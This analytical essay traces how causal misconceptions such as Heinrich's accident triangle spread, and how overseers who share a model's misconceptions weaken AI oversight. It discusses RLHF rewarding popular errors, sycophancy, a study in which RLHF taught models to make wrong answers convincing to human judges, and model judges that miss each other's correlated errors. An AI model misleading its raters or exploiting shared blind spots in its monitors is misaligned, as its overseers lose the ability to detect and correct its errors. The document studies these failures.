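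Heinrich's ratio can't apply to every kind of accident. For example, a construction worker who falls from the tenth floor does not have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping injury. Heinrich also counted any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner as a "major injury", and most of these were not fractures. His triangle therefore never gave a ratio of minor accidents to deaths, although people often use it that way.

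Many companies have concluded that preventing minor accidents reduces serious ones in proportion. US insurance data contradict this. Between 1999 and 2003, claims worth less than $2,000 fell about five times as much as claims above $50,000.

A weaker claim, that minor accidents help predict deaths, has better support. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, analysed 27,466 US mines from 2000 to 2012. Mines that lost or restricted more than 100 working days through injuries in one year were 17 times as likely to have a death the next year as mines with none. Much of this difference was due to size, since larger mines have more accidents of every kind, and adjusting for hours worked reduced the ratio to 2.7.

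So a company can use minor accidents to find its more dangerous sites. But preventing those accidents may not prevent many deaths, because different kinds of accident cause deaths. The table shows some of the main kinds of accident in the same mines.

| Kind of accident | Deaths | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks | 28.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
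| Machinery | 18.8% | 11.3% | Not in top ten |
| Slip or fall | 9.8% | 24.7% | Not in top ten |
| Roof fall | 8.8% | 3.4% | 73.2% |
| Handling material | Not in top ten | 33.7% | Not in top ten |

A mine that taught everyone to lift properly might prevent many back injuries and hardly any deaths. (The last column partly reflects US reporting rules, which cover unplanned roof falls but not every box that somebody drops.)

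A defender of Heinrich could reply that poor management is the underlying cause of both the back injuries and the deaths. These data can't rule that out, because they record that a roof fell but not why it was weak. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) cites studies on both sides. *Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018) argues for a common origin on the grounds that accidents in all US job categories become rarer with severity according to a power law. But many unrelated processes produce power laws, so the pattern is weak evidence about what causes accidents.

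### How the numbers stay in circulation

Few people who discuss Heinrich's ideas have read his original work, according to the description of Busch (2021), a book reappraising that work. This may explain why his numbers change as people repeat them.

For example, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) present the ratio as the "Heinrich Law" in the background section of *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection*. In their version, the 300 accidents without injury have become 300 unsafe acts or conditions, and one of the 29 minor incidents "will inevitably lead to" a serious injury, a death or a major disaster. They used a language model to generate artificial data for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make mistakes at work. The ratio doesn't seem to have affected these data, which they based on workload ratings from nuclear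 reactor operators. But the paper adds another confident statement of the law to the text that future models may learn from.

*Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* estimates an explosion rate of 1.25 per 1,000 foundries a year, although the researchers knew of only one explosion in 11 years among about 24,000 Chinese foundries. Counting only that explosion gives a rate of about 1 per 264,000 foundries a year. The paper's estimate matches the rate that 330 explosions would give, so Heinrich's ratio seems to have raised it 330-fold.

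Accounts of the evidence for the ratio also differ in the number of accidents. The foundry paper traces the ratio to 550,000 accidents, Yorio and Moore mention about 50,000, and Heinrich's fourth edition mentions just over 5,000.

Some sources repeat the numbers with caveats. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a guideline for intensive care units in India, includes both of Heinrich's claims but notes that the "law" was only an estimate. Models can also learn from critics such as Manuele. Nobody seems to have measured whether the claims or the criticisms are more common in training text.

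### Blaming the last person to act

Manuele describes an accident that a single cause would not fully explain. An auditor advises a company to replace a worn-out gas alarm. Managers refuse and cut the maintenance staff by a third. Supervisors let people enter the area without the required gas test. Eventually the alarm fails, and the gas kills a worker who entered without testing.

The worker's decision not to test for gas was a real cause, since a test would probably have revealed it. But a working alarm or supervisors who enforced the rule could also have prevented the death. Blaming only the worker is a misconception and not just a simplification, because it may lead the company to retrain its staff and leave the broken alarm in place.

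Besnard and Hollnagel (2014), in *I want to believe*, describe six myths of industrial safety, including beliefs about human error, following procedures and root causes. They argue that such myths make safety easier to manage but less effective. Manuele notes that managers find it easier to retrain a worker than to fix the system. Unlike people who believe in a useless cold remedy, a manager who blames a worker may benefit from the mistake by avoiding expense and blame.

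### What models do with accidents

*G-SHARE* (Xiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could classify short reports of human error at Chinese nuclear power plants. In the main test, a version of Qwen3 answered nine questions about each report, such as whether a procedure existed and whether it was correct. The answers determined which of seven categories the event belonged to. One expert had classified 30 of the 266 reports for comparison.

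| Expert's category | Reports | Model agreed | Model's other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 23 | 23 | None |
| Management deficiency | 3 | 0 | Violation (2), insufficient knowledge (1) |
| Deliberate sabotage | 3 | 1 | Violation (2) |
| Negligence | 1 | 1 | None |

The model agreed with the expert on 25 of the 30 reports (83%), but always answering "violation" would have matched 23. Across all 266 reports, it answered "violation" 262 times and never answered "management deficiency". Xiao and colleagues conclude that when a report only implies that a procedure was faulty, the model tends to blame the operator. In two of the three management cases, it missed the fault in the procedure.

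Three cases are very few, and the instructions may have caused part of the problem. They seem to have included how common each category was, which would push a model toward "violation". With an earlier set of instructions, the model chose "violation" only 144 times, but it still chose "management deficiency" just 3 times and missed the same three cases. When asked for a category directly, without the nine questions, it got one of the three right.

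The expert's answers may also focus too much on operators. Each event had to have a single category, much as Heinrich gave each accident a single cause, and none of the nine questions was about staffing, fatigue or the design of equipment. A model could match the expert perfectly and still miss why an operator broke a rule.

Several studies of aviation accidents use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which covers causes from a pilot's unsafe act up to the decisions of an organisation's managers. In *The process of training ChatGPT using HFACS to analyse aviation accident reports*, Saunders, Hu and Li (2024) found that ChatGPT tended to misclassify causes related to pilots' behaviour and decisions.

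Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accident investigation via LLMs reasoning*, got better results by taking GPT-4o through HFACS step by step. From witness accounts of accidents in general aviation, which includes most private flying, the model inferred some kinds of human error better than experts did. But the instructions asked it for the pilot's unsafe acts and the conditions that led to them. Success at this task doesn't show whether a model would also consider maintenance or management. (For a private flight, there may be no management to consider.)

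Models have done worse when asked to analyse a whole system. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out two kinds of analysis without help. One examines how a system's safety controls could fail, and the other how ordinary variations in different activities could combine to cause harm. Both chatbots failed to use systems thinking and didn't follow up on their earlier answers. The lack of follow-up may partly explain the failure, since these analyses build up in stages.

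A chatbot may give a broader explanation of an accident only when someone asks for one. Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025), in *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 about British Airways flight 5390, which lost a cockpit windscreen in 1990 after a maintenance worker fitted the wrong bolts. Its first answer covered only maintenance technicians and their procedures. When the researchers asked it to include the airline's quality control and the aviation authority, its analysis was closer to their own. When they later asked it to consider every level of the system, it also mentioned economic policy and weak regulation.

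This resembles the medical results, in which models often had the right information but didn't use it until a question called for it. But Fowler and colleagues studied only one famous accident and used an old model. ChatGPT may also have added regulators and managers only because the researchers had named them.

### Bias in the model or in the report

When a model attributes an accident to an operator, it may be following a report that mentions nobody else. Investigators know how an accident ended, so a worker's choice can look more obviously wrong to them than it did at the time. Reiman and Rollenhagen discuss this hindsight bias in safety management, along with the tendency to attribute people's behaviour to their character instead of their circumstances. In G-SHARE, the researchers also selected reports that explicitly described what an operator did, and most were a few sentences long.

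Advice that a model gives without being shown a report is better evidence about the model itself. In *The risks of using ChatGPT to obtain common safety-related information and advice*, Oviedo-Trespalacios, Peden and colleagues (2023) had experts assess ChatGPT 3.5's answers on nine subjects, including burnout and fatigue when operating heavy machinery, and found that it emphasised individual responsibility. The model may have learned this emphasis from human writing, but such advice may also be more useful to the person asking, because a tired machine operator can take a break more easily than they can change the shift system.

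To separate the two kinds of bias, a tester could write several reports of the gas accident. One would mention only the missed test, and another would add the broken alarm, the staff cuts and the supervisors' behaviour. If a model still blamed only the worker after reading the full report, the bias would be in the model. If it did so only after reading the short one, the missing information would be the more likely reason, although a careful model should point out that the report has too little information to settle the cause. In a third version, the worker would follow every rule and still die, which would show whether the model invents a human error. Experienced investigators should read the same reports, because they might make the same mistakes.

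No published study seems to have tested language models on Heinrich's claims themselves. Asking whether unsafe acts cause 88% of accidents might be too easy, since the criticism may be in a model's training data. A more revealing prompt would have a manager ask how many unsafe acts a company must eliminate to prevent one death. A good answer would explain that the triangle can't supply such a number, but that a site with many injuries still deserves attention. A tester who accepted only "Heinrich was wrong" could mark down a correct answer that drew on the mine data.

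## What happens when the overseer holds the same misconception

The manager who asks a model how many unsafe acts to eliminate may also judge the answer. If the manager believes in Heinrich's triangle, an invented number will seem more helpful than a correct answer, which will seem evasive. Anyone who rates a model's answers in training or reviews them in use can make the same mistake.

| | Overseer knows the correct answer | Overseer holds the misconception |
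|---|---|---|
| Model gives the correct answer | Overseer accepts a correct answer | Overseer marks a correct answer wrong |
| Model gives the folk answer | Overseer catches the error | Overseer accepts a shared error |

Both cases in the last column are failures of oversight that don't look like failures. When the overseer accepts a shared error, the model and the overseer agree, which usually seems like a good sign. When the overseer marks a correct answer wrong, the rejection is recorded as a caught mistake. A clinician who held one of the false beliefs about race described earlier could fail in both ways while reviewing a medical model.

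An overseer with a different false belief is less of a problem. Someone who thinks whisky cures colds might still reject the claim that homeopathic pills do. Overseers can also look things up, so a misconception does not guarantee a bad judgement. But a model and an overseer are more likely to share a popular misconception than an obscure one.

### How a popular error becomes a reward

Mistaken ratings during post-training can change how the model answers everyone, whereas a mistaken review of a finished model's answer affects only that answer. The best-known way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a *reward model* or *preference model*, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. They then train the language model to give answers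 that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

The usual reward model assumes that the gap between two scores, *r*, determines how often raters prefer answer A to answer B:

Pr(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which gives r_A − r_B = ln(Pr(A preferred) / Pr(B preferred)).

Suppose someone takes a homeopathic pill for a cold, gets better and asks why they recovered. One answer credits the pill, and the other explains that colds clear up by themselves. Both answers are equally long, polite and well written. If 70% of raters prefer the answer that credits the pill, its reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

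Suppose also that the original model gave the folk answer 25% of the time. The training has to balance reward against the penalty. In the best balance, the odds of the folk answer are the original odds multiplied by e^(gap/weight), where the weight sets the strength of the penalty. With a weight of 0.5,

- original odds: 0.25/0.75 = 0.33
- new odds: 0.33 × e^(0.85/0.5) = 0.33 × 5.44 = 1.81
- new probability: 1.81/(1 + 1.81) = 64%.

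The model was mostly right before the ratings and mostly wrong afterwards. The folk answer would have risen to 44% with a penalty weight of 1 and to 91% with a weight of 0.25. The majority of raters determines which answer becomes more common, and the penalty limits how much more common it becomes.

The folk answer can win 70% of comparisons even if fewer than 70% of the raters hold the misconception. If 40% hold it and the other 60% have no idea and choose at random, the folk answer wins 40% plus half of 60%, which is 70%.

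The damage may also spread to other subjects, as it did when Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on false answers. They trained it directly on the answers rather than using ratings, but a reward model that gives high scores to several popular errors might have the same effect.

### What raters reward

Real raters judge whole answers, so a popular belief probably affects their choices less than in the example. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. If a popular belief had that large an effect, 56% of raters would prefer the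 folk answer, and training would raise that answer's share from 25% to 35% instead of to 64%.

A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates justified from unjustified agreement. It used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. The table covers three sets of human ratings. The first column of figures leaves out pairs whose answers were equally agreeable. The other two show, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one.

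| Ratings | More agreeable answer preferred | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 59% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 59% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 52% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters therefore preferred agreement only modestly, and much of that preference was for agreement with people who were right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to their own prompts. Someone who has just made a false claim is probably a worse judge of the correction than an outsider. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes studies with a similar result, in which users rated agreeable answers higher for quality and trusted agreeable models more. A developer that trains on its users' ratings may therefore reward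 more errors than one that pays annotators.

Automated graders can have the same weakness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a grader that scored answers on values that seemed likely to reward agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points more common than with instructions that played those values down. Values picked at random sometimes raised that rate and sometimes lowered it.

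All these results concern agreement with a user, which is not quite the same as a rater sharing the misconception. A rater who believes in homeopathy would prefer the folk answer even if the user had expressed no opinion. Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing this with 266 misconceptions, many of them causal, such as that wet hair in cold weather causes colds and that sugar makes children hyperactive. For each, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception to one that corrected it.

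The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may reflect a preference for length and detail more than a shared misconception, since the bare correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the claim was wrong, it usually scored higher. But on the hardest misconceptions, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

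A further test measured how those mistakes affect which answers get selected. The researchers told a model to agree with the user, collected 4,096 of its answers to each misconception, and used a scorer to select the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model selected an answer that agreed with the user about 75% of the time. A scorer that always preferred truthful answers selected one that agreed with the user about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful answer. The candidates came from the same model in both cases, so most of the bad selections were due to the preference model's scoring.

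### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

A model may also learn what persuades raters, which would make its remaining errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models and paid people to judge their answers within a few minutes. In one test, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its choice. After RLHF, people accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%, though it was right about as often as before. On programming problems, the rate rose by 18.3 points. Some of the trained model's arguments contained subtle causal fallacies.

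*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the experiment's software cut the stories so short that the model could not have known the answer to at least 86% of the questions. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible.

The critics then reran one of the three setups with the full stories and a newer language model. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the part with human judges.

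*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* includes a reply in which the original researchers defend the design. They argue that a reward model without the story is a realistic stand-in for people with too little time to check long documents.

The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary RLHF, and the original figures don't reliably show how much commercial training misleads people. But comparing the two versions of the experiment is useful for understanding shared misconceptions. Training improved accuracy when the scorer could see the story, but rewarded plausible arguments when it could not. A rater with a misconception is in some ways worse than a scorer without the story, because the rater already believes the wrong answer.

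### When the model knows more than its supervisor

A capable model might learn what its raters are trying to reward without copying their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea by training strong models on labels from weak ones. They measured how much of the difference between the two the strong model, or student, kept:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

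Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap.

A version of GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Students copied some of their supervisors' errors, but larger students copied fewer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF.

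These experiments may understate how readily models copy folk misconceptions. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably be good at representing human behaviour, which could make human errors easier to copy than a weak model's errors. A model has been trained on thousands of posts by people who believe in a remedy, but probably on little text containing a small model's odd mistakes. In a further experiment with artificial errors, students did worse when the errors were easier to imitate. Folk errors are easy to imitate because they follow a simple rule.

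The confidence term could also backfire. It helps a student that already leans toward the correct answer keep that answer despite the overseer's mistake, but if pretraining has left the student leaning toward the folk answer, the term would make it more confident in the error.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also finds that the main limits come from the supervisor and the training objective. It warns against training a strong model for too long on a weak supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues saw this problem in some runs, where accuracy rose at first and then fell as the student began to fit its supervisor's mistakes.

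### Expert raters and checkable rewards

Developers can reply that they don't have to rely on the average person's opinion. In the homeopathy example, suppose a quarter of the comparisons went to experts who always chose the correct answer. The folk answer would win 52.5% of comparisons instead of 70%, and training would raise it only from 25% to 29%. If experts made more than about 29% of the comparisons, training would make the folk answer less common.

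This works only if the experts don't share the misconception. Physicians gave a useless drug high ratings in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, and some of the most experienced people in workplace safety still teach Heinrich's numbers. None of the rating studies above compared experts with lay people on popular misconceptions, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Developers can also replace opinions with a reward that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. The critics' version of the story experiment suggests why access to the evidence helps, although its reward still came from a preference model. A program could check some causal claims. For example, a developer could describe a randomised trial and reward the model for reporting the result correctly. It is harder to see how a program would check an explanation of why an accident happened or rents rose. Someone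 would have to write the answer key, and if the key contained a folk misconception, it would reward the error every time, whereas 30% of the raters in the example still chose the truth.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

Once a model is in use, an overseer reads its answers and tries to catch the errors. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and the overseer misses 17% of errors, about 1.7% of answers will be errors that nobody catches, but only if the overseer is no more likely to miss the model's errors than any others.

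Eckhardt and Lee worked out what happens otherwise in 1985, for teams who write separate versions of the same program. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to one party that produces work and another that checks it. For each kind of claim, let *b* be the chance that the model gets it wrong and *t* the chance that the overseer misses the error. Then

missed errors = E[b × t] = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t),

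where E is the average over all the claims the model makes. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the overseer tends to miss errors on the same kinds of claim that the model gets wrong.

Suppose a tenth of a model's claims concern subjects with a folk misconception, which the model and the overseer often share.

| Kind of claim | Share of claims | Model's error rate (b) | Overseer's miss rate (t) | Missed errors, as a share of all claims |
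|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk misconception exists | 10% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.80% |
| All others | 90% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.45% |
| Average or total | 100% | 0.105 | 0.17 | 5.25% |

If the model's and the overseer's errors were independent, the overseer would miss errors in 0.105 × 0.17 = 1.8% of claims. The true figure is 5.25%, almost three times as high, and the covariance accounts for the other 3.5 percentage points. Folk misconceptions make up 91% (4.80/5.25) of the missed errors, although the subjects they concern make up only a tenth of the claims.

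When the overseer shares the model's misconception, review can make the approved answers less accurate than the model's original ones. Suppose the model gets 60 of every 100 answers wrong. The overseer accepts 80% of the wrong answers and rejects 80% of the correct ones, because the correct ones contradict the folk belief. The overseer then approves 48 wrong answers and 8 correct ones, so 86% of the approved answers (48 of 56) are wrong, compared with 60% before review.

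An overseer's average skill matters less than where their mistakes fall. Another overseer might also miss 17% of errors on average, but only 10% of those on folk subjects and about 18% of the rest. That overseer would miss 1.4% instead of 5.25%, which is lower than the rate expected under independence.

Ghanem suggests measuring the problem by dividing the share of the model's errors that an overseer misses by the share of errors planted by someone else that they miss. In the example, the overseer misses half of the model's errors (5.25 of 10.5) but would miss only 17% of errors planted evenly across all the claims, so the ratio is 2.9. A ratio of 1 would mean the failures were independent.

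The ratio can be high even if nobody has a misconception. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation was that some problems are hard for everyone, so a reviewer who finds tax law confusing may miss a model's errors in tax law. The formula also assumes that, for a given kind of claim, the model's answer does not influence the overseer's judgement. A persuasive explanation could raise the miss rate further.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes

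The best early evidence that people's errors coincide comes from software. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and was told not to discuss it with the others.

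The programs were very reliable, and six of them passed all one million random tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, this should have happened on about 126 tests.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but fails on a computer with limited precision. Programs from the two universities also shared faults, so shared teachers can't be the whole explanation. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes.

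Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may have been harder than others, or that ordinary testing may remove unusual faults and leave behind those that reflect "typical human misconceptions". The second explanation would match the invented example, in which the overseer caught most of the scattered errors and the shared ones made up nearly all of the rest.

Supporters of voting systems disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But at least one recent repetition, which used AI agents instead of students, reproduced the main finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents running 23 different models and kept the 48 programs that passed an initial test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests,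 compared with about 115 expected.

Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, so the rest must have failed an average of about 416 times. That is nearly all of the 429 tests on which any two programs failed together. Voting hardly helped in those groups, presumably because two of the three programs contained the same mistake.

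Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but Knight and Leveson did not think their version of the specification was ambiguous. The agents' errors were also in geometry and coding, so neither experiment measures how often people or models share a false belief about causes.

### Models that check other models

Developers increasingly use one model to judge another, and the two may have learned from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

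Models from the same company shared more errors, as might be expected. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are right, so the measure asks how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieve:

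similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of a set of yes/no questions. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

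Part of the trend with accuracy may have a less worrying explanation. Accurate models fail mostly on questions with an unusually tempting wrong answer. They may also appear to fail together when they are right and the answer key is wrong, and such questions would make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors. Even so, tempting wrong answers are the kind of error that a second model needs to catch.

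Both studies found that similarity between models affects how they judge each other. Kim and colleagues had models act as judges, using each judge's own answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It gave too little credit to more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. These are the two failures of oversight in the table of four cases.

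Goel and colleagues asked nine language models to judge written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For instance, one Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

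Goel and colleagues also repeated the weak-to-strong training experiment with 12 pairs of models, and students gained more from supervisors that were less like them. Two models that agree about a popular remedy may therefore be repeating the same error, and checking whether they are consistent with each other would not reveal it.

### People who check models

Much less is known about how much people's errors overlap with those of the models they check. Ghanem treats this as an open question but expects less overlap than between two models, because people and models learn from different data in different ways. That seems reasonable for security flaws in software, Ghanem's subject, but is less convincing for folk misconceptions, which models learn from text that people wrote.

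Error rates alone don't show whether human reviewers will catch a model's mistakes. In Koopman and Zuccon's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only about four of the 50 psychology myths, far fewer than people did. For the same error rates, reviewers will miss most of the model's errors if nearly everyone believes those four myths, but will catch them easily if hardly anyone does.

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk found that models tend to choose the same wrong answers as students, which is some evidence that models and people share misconceptions. But the students were answering questions, and a person who would choose a wrong answer in a test might still notice that a model's explanation of it makes no sense.

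Sharma and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They ranked 266 misconceptions by how likely Claude 2 rated each to be true, and asked five crowdworkers to choose between an answer that agreed with each misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true, so *b* and *t* in the formula rose together.

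Several features of the test may have exaggerated this pattern. The researchers selected the agreeing answers to be as persuasive as possible, and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up. Some of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claim that learning a foreign language improves critical thinking. The researchers acknowledge that a few of their "misconceptions" may be true, so crowdworkers who chose the agreeing answer on those items may have been right.

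The way people review answers could also create overlap between their errors and the model's. Ghanem predicts that reviewers will miss more of a model's errors if they see its verdict before forming their own, and cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues as indirect support. In that experiment, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to think their code was secure.

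A study of folk causal beliefs could measure both effects. Researchers would first ask reviewers what they believe about, say, 100 causal claims, half of them subject to a known misconception. Some weeks later, the same reviewers would judge a model's answers about those claims, mixed with planted errors that few people believe. The first round would show which of the model's errors each reviewer already believed, and the second would show how many more the model's answers persuaded them to accept.

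## Checks that can catch a shared mistake

If a model and its overseer both believe that homeopathic pills cure colds, asking either to recheck the claim probably won't help. A check can catch the mistake only if it adds information that doesn't depend on that belief, such as a count of people who recovered without the pills. Several common safeguards don't meet this condition, or meet it only partly.

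### Asking a second model

Developers often have a second model check the first and trust the answer if the two agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often the answer is wrong when models agree. They had 15 open models judge claims from five datasets, including simple facts, film reviews and the popular falsehoods in TruthfulQA. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters.

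*False agreement* occurs when two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from errors that tend to coincide, much as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 ≈ 9.8%.

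Pairing models from different families barely helped. The correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures come from *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families, rising from 8.4% to 8.9%.

This is because, under the formula, a correlation of 0.26 would still leave 8.2% false agreement in the example, whereas cutting each model's error rate to 15% would reduce it to 6.8%. Some of the models that appeared only in cross-family pairs were also less accurate, which hid part of the benefit of pairing across families. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more from measuring a pair's shared errors than from checking which companies made the two models.

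When the researchers used the models' own yes-or-no answers, up to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, depending on the dataset. For simple facts, the figure was under 3%. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and half of the claims in this test were false, so the rate in ordinary use may well be lower.

### Contradictions that both models accept

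An overseer with a misconception can't measure false agreement directly, because that requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues therefore propose the *consistency floor*, a minimum estimate that needs no answer key. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false.

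Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each with a true claim and a false claim. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, both accept the false claim and reject the true one. The researchers call this a *shared flip*, and a consistently held misconception produces it.

| Both models' position | "The pills shorten colds" | "The pills do not shorten colds" | Contradiction? |
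|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Reject | Accept | No |
| Confused | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| Folk misconception | Accept | Reject | No |

The first and last rows look equally sensible to someone who doesn't know whether the pills work. Gorbett and colleagues prove that you can't use the verdicts to tell them apart without some assumption about which claims are true.

After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in their answers, depending on the dataset. But they had to leave out TruthfulQA because its answers aren't exact opposites, so the floor hasn't been tested on the kind of error it seems least able to catch.

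A broader check might compare the belief with other things the models accept. For example, the belief that a homeopathic remedy works could be compared with the chemistry of a remedy that has almost none of its ingredient left. Krestnikov's small models resisted a false rule better when their training text included a cross-check of this kind. However, believers often explain the conflict away, for example by claiming that water remembers the ingredient, and a model can learn that explanation too.

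Gorbett and colleagues also took the claims that both models accepted and trained a detector to rank them by how likely they were to be shared errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. When the researchers trained it on the other datasets and applied it to TruthfulQA, which tests for popular falsehoods, only 40% of the claims it ranked most suspicious were false, compared with 36% of claims picked at random.

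### Checking against outcomes

Trials and natural experiments can show what happens without the supposed cause, which neither the model nor the overseer can discover through reasoning alone. In a natural experiment, something other than the researcher divides similar cases into groups. For example, if a city limited rents only in buildings finished before a certain year, economists could compare buildings finished just before and just after that year. The insurance claims that contradicted Heinrich's triangle were a rougher check of the same kind.

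An overseer can still misread the outcomes. Participants in a study by Barreiro and colleagues believed a useless drug worked even after seeing that a coin toss determined who received it. It is safer to have a program calculate the difference between the groups, and to choose the comparison before anyone sees the result.

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a procedure with both features. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 run social science studies on four datasets, including British health records and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In one version, the model did everything, including writing the analysis code. In the other, fixed code prepared the data and calculated the results. A person had to approve the research question and the method before seeing those results, and then decide whether the study was fit to publish.

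Critical failures fell from 72 of 100 runs to 16 of 100. Another 80 runs suggested that the fixed code and the human decisions each contributed to the drop. The reviewers still judged that 35% of the studies had no credible way to establish a cause, compared with 69% when the model did everything.

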